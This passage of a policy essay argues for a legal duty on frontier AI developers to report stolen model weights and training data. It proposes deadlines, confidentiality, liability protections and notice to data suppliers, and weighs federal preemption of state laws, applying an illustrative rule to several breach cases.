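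The law could reduce this problem by naming events that start the reporting period, such as a written finding by any member of the security staff, a warning from a host, or a message from an outside investigator or the police. The period could also start when the available evidence would have convinced a reasonable security team, so that a company could not gain time by leaving the finding unwritten. Lawyers would still argue over close cases, as they do under the breach statutes, but if the penalties targeted concealment, a developer that reported a day or two late in good faith would have little to fear.

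Early notices will sometimes be wrong or incomplete, like Fireworks' first warning to Notion. Errors do much less damage in a confidential notice to an agency, because the developer can correct them a week later and no one will have changed a password or sold shares in response.

### What to put in the report and who may read it

A useful report explains how the thief got in, and other thieves could use that information. If the first notice described an unrepaired flaw and then leaked, it could enable a second theft. Even a vague public announcement might encourage other criminals by confirming that a developer's defenses had failed.

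The best answer is to collect the dangerous details later and keep them out of public view. The first notice needs only the name of the model, the approximate dates, a few words on the suspected route and a person to call. A phrase such as "through a supplier's credentials" is enough for the office to start asking whether other developers use the same supplier, but does not reveal how to repeat the attack.

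Confidentiality does not fully solve the problem, because an agency with a file on the weaknesses of every leading developer is itself an attractive target. In the Storm-0558 case, for example, hackers broke into government email. The office could limit the danger by reading the most sensitive technical evidence on the developer's premises and keeping only its own conclusions. It could also delete details it no longer needed.

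The questions that Arnold and Llerena asked about the Hugging Face intrusion need little adaptation for the full report. They include how long the company took to stop the breach, whether any harm was continuing, and what the company still did not understand. A report on stolen weights should also cover how complete the copy is, since half a model may be useless, and what the developer's safety tests found when the model ran without its usual safeguards.

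A purely secret system has drawbacks too. Arnold and Llerena note that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, helped people understand the Hugging Face case by discussing the published facts. Permanent secrecy would prevent such discussion and leave investors in private companies uninformed. A drafter could require the office to publish an account of each confirmed theft once the developer had fixed the weakness, with a maximum delay of perhaps a year. Developers would probably object to being named. An account that omitted the developer's name would still help security staff elsewhere, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one it was.

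### Protection from liability

A reporting duty could leave the government knowing less than before, because a developer cannot report a theft it never notices. If discovering a theft leads to an investigation, a falling share price and lawsuits, some managers may keep fewer logs or ask fewer questions about a strange transfer. Arnold and Llerena raise a similar concern about risk assessments. If a duty to report arises only from an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company does best by assessing carelessly or not at all.

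Their remedy is a minimum standard, which would also work for theft. The law could require developers to record every access to covered weights, keep the records for a year or two, and investigate transfers above a certain size. A developer that failed to do so would break the law even if nothing had been stolen.

Congress could also make reporting safer for companies. CIRCIA bars lawsuits against a company for submitting a required report and keeps the report out of evidence in court, but it does not protect the company from lawsuits over the attack itself. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 similarly protects companies that share technical information about threats. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that a draft federal AI bill would extend that act through fiscal year 2035.

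Such protection need not let careless companies escape blame if the law protects only the report itself. A customer suing over a theft could still question the developer's engineers and demand its logs, but could not use the report as evidence against the developer. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers already discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong. A developer's lawyers would have less reason to water down a report that plaintiffs could not use in court.

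Hiding a theft should cost a company more than the theft itself. If the maximum penalty were $1 million, as it is for a first violation of the state AI laws, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might willingly pay it. A penalty tied to revenue, like the EU's, would be harder to ignore, and personal penalties for managers who knowingly hid a theft would be harder still.

### A two-stage rule applied to four cases

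Suppose Congress combined these choices in the following rule. It is an illustration, not one of the pending bills.

| Element | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Covered weights | Finished or unfinished weights of a frontier model, unless the public can download them |
| Trigger | Reasonable belief that someone copied the weights without permission, or controlled an account or machine from which they could have done so |
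| First notice | Within 72 hours, confidential, one page |
| Full report | Within 30 days of the first notice, with updates until the investigation ends |
| False alarm | The developer withdraws the notice and explains why in a paragraph |
| Hosts and cloud companies | Tell the developer within 24 hours of forming the same belief |
| Recipient | One federal office, which informs the FBI and the developer's home state |
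| Use in court | The notice and report are not evidence against the company, but the underlying facts are |

The extended duty to report resembles the federal rule on dangerous germs and toxins, which requires a laboratory to notify the government of a loss immediately and file a written form within seven days. The period is longer here because companies take a long time to reconstruct a theft of data.

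The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum would not have required a notice under this rule. The hacker took details of designs that employees had discussed, but reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. If OpenAI had been unsure of this for the first few days, and had good reason to fear that the hacker could access the weights, it would have had to send a notice, which it could have withdrawn later.

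The rule could also cover design secrets, which a rival may value as highly as weights, but it would be hard to decide which leaks count. Engineers take methods with them when they change jobs, so a rule that covered every leak would require a report almost every time an engineer left. It seems better to accept voluntary reports about design secrets, perhaps with the same protection in court, and to require a report only when an outsider breaks into a system that the developer has set aside for its most sensitive research.

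The Mythos case also falls outside the rule as written. The group sent requests to a model running on Anthropic's service, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that it could have copied the weights. This gap is unsatisfactory because Anthropic had restricted the model as dangerous. Requiring reports of all unauthorized use would be a mistake, since it would cover every shared password. A narrower clause could cover unauthorized use of a model that the developer had restricted for safety reasons. Few models would qualify, and the developer would already have decided that the model could be dangerous if the wrong people used it. Under that clause, Anthropic would have had to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that outsiders were using the model.

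A developer might avoid the clause by giving commercial reasons for a restriction. The office could then look at the developer's published safety tests instead of its press release.

The intrusion at Fireworks shows why the rule needs a separate duty for hosts. Fireworks would have had 24 hours to tell each customer whose unfinished model it reasonably believed the intruder had reached. The customer would then check whether its model qualified. Most of these models probably would not, because companies often use hosts to adapt open models, whose originals a thief could download for free. The government would get no report about those models, but the customers would still know about the intrusion.

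Suppose that one of them was a frontier developer and that investigators first had good evidence about the models on October 20, 2026, a hypothetical date. Fireworks would have had to tell the developer by October 21, and the developer would have had to give notice by October 24, 16 days before Fireworks' public update. A rule that required confirmed copying might never have applied, because Fireworks' public statements describe what the intruder reached but do not establish that the intruder took complete files.

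In the last case, an engineer with permission to open a developer's best model uploads the weights to a personal storage account on Monday, March 1, 2027. An alert records a large transfer. On Wednesday, March 3, an analyst matches the size and names of the files to the model. The notice is due on Saturday, March 6, and if the developer sends it that day, the full report is due on April 5.

The engineer might argue that there was no theft, because opening the weights was part of the job. The rule therefore has to treat copying beyond the permitted purpose as copying without permission. Otherwise it would not cover leaks like Meta's and Mistral's. If the engineer had only wanted a backup and the developer deleted the copy within an hour, the developer would still have to file a notice, but its full report could be half a page long.

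This case also shows that a deadline cannot make a company report a theft it has not discovered. Google did not learn of Linwei Ding's uploads until months after they had ended. The illustrative rule's 72-hour deadline would have started only then, so the requirement to record and investigate transfers might do more good than the deadline.

### Telling the people whose training data it was

The 2026 proposals concentrate on models, though California legislators introduced two bills in December that Newsweek describes as limits on how companies use personal data. Assembly Bill 11 would prohibit the sale or sharing of sensitive personal information with third parties, and Assembly Bill 25 would restrict the use of workers' information to train systems that could eliminate their jobs. A worker whose recordings were stolen would need a different kind of law, which could be written in two ways.

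A legislature could extend the duty to training data by adding private conversations with a chatbot, recorded interviews and individuals' access keys to the list of personal information in the breach statutes. It could also create a separate duty to notify whoever supplied the data. An AI provider that lost a training file would then have to notify the expert who wrote it, the customer who uploaded it or the publisher who licensed it, regardless of what the file contained.

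| Whose material a thief took | Longer list of personal information | Duty to tell suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's recorded interview | Notice, if the list includes recordings | Notice |
| A user's chats, kept for training | Notice, if the list includes conversations | Notice |
| A developer's unreleased test questions | No notice | Notice |
| A publisher's licensed books | No notice | Notice |
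| A relative's illness, described in a user's chat | Notice, if the provider can find her | No notice |
| A public web page | No notice | No notice |

Expanding the list of data covered by state breach laws would build on an existing system. Every state has a breach law, companies know how to comply with it, and attorneys general know how to enforce it. But the list applies to every business, not just AI providers. If it included "private conversations", a dentist whose email account was hacked might have to notify everyone who had ever sent a message, and people already receive more notices than they read. A legislature could limit the addition to conversations with automated systems, or follow Europe in requiring notice to individuals only when the risk to them is high.

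It would also leave a provider with the hardest task under the current law, searching free text to identify the people in it. A duty to notify suppliers avoids most of that work. A company that pays the writers and knows which account each file came from can identify them without reading a million answers. Mercor could have told its experts and clients about their missing files long before its June letters, and sent the details about Social Security numbers later.

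Large customers already negotiate contracts that require notice, so a statute would give them little beyond a minimum, and companies could object that it is unnecessary. The duty would matter more to people who cannot negotiate, such as a freelance doctor paid by the hour to grade answers. It would also help when data passes through several companies. A publisher may have a contract with a data broker but none with the developer that bought the archive from the broker. Each company would have a few days to tell the one it got the data from, so notice would reach the publisher.

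The duty to suppliers would not help the relative in the table, who supplied nothing, or the people described in text that a developer collected from the web. The two approaches therefore work better together. A legislature that wanted to start with one might choose the supplier duty, since it is cheaper to carry out and reaches several victims whom breach law ignores. It could then add recordings and individuals' access keys to the existing list, since these are fairly easy to define and the people concerned can take some action.

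### The draft federal override

Congress might prevent states from doing some of this. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years after enactment, it would override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek notes that it could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December.

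Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the bill as overriding state laws "targeting the development of AI models". A state duty to report stolen weights may or may not fit that description. A developer could argue that it does, because the duty applies only to companies that train frontier models and is part of a law about how they train them. The state could reply that theft is not part of developing a model. That argument would be stronger if the stolen model was finished and already in use by customers than if it was still being trained.

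The same draft would keep some regulation by requiring large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. But disclosing what a model might do is different from reporting its theft. If Congress passed the override without a federal duty to report theft, and courts read the override broadly, states could not impose their own duty until the three years had ended.

By December, Congress had other options. According to Transformer, none of the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would override stronger state laws, although the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, Trahan, also helped write the June draft. California could keep amending its weights clause under any of the three.

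The June draft is less likely to override general breach statutes than AI laws, because breach statutes apply to dentists and shops as well as developers and do not target model development. A state worried about the override could therefore protect training data through its breach statute, and require any business that loses data it received from someone else to tell the supplier.
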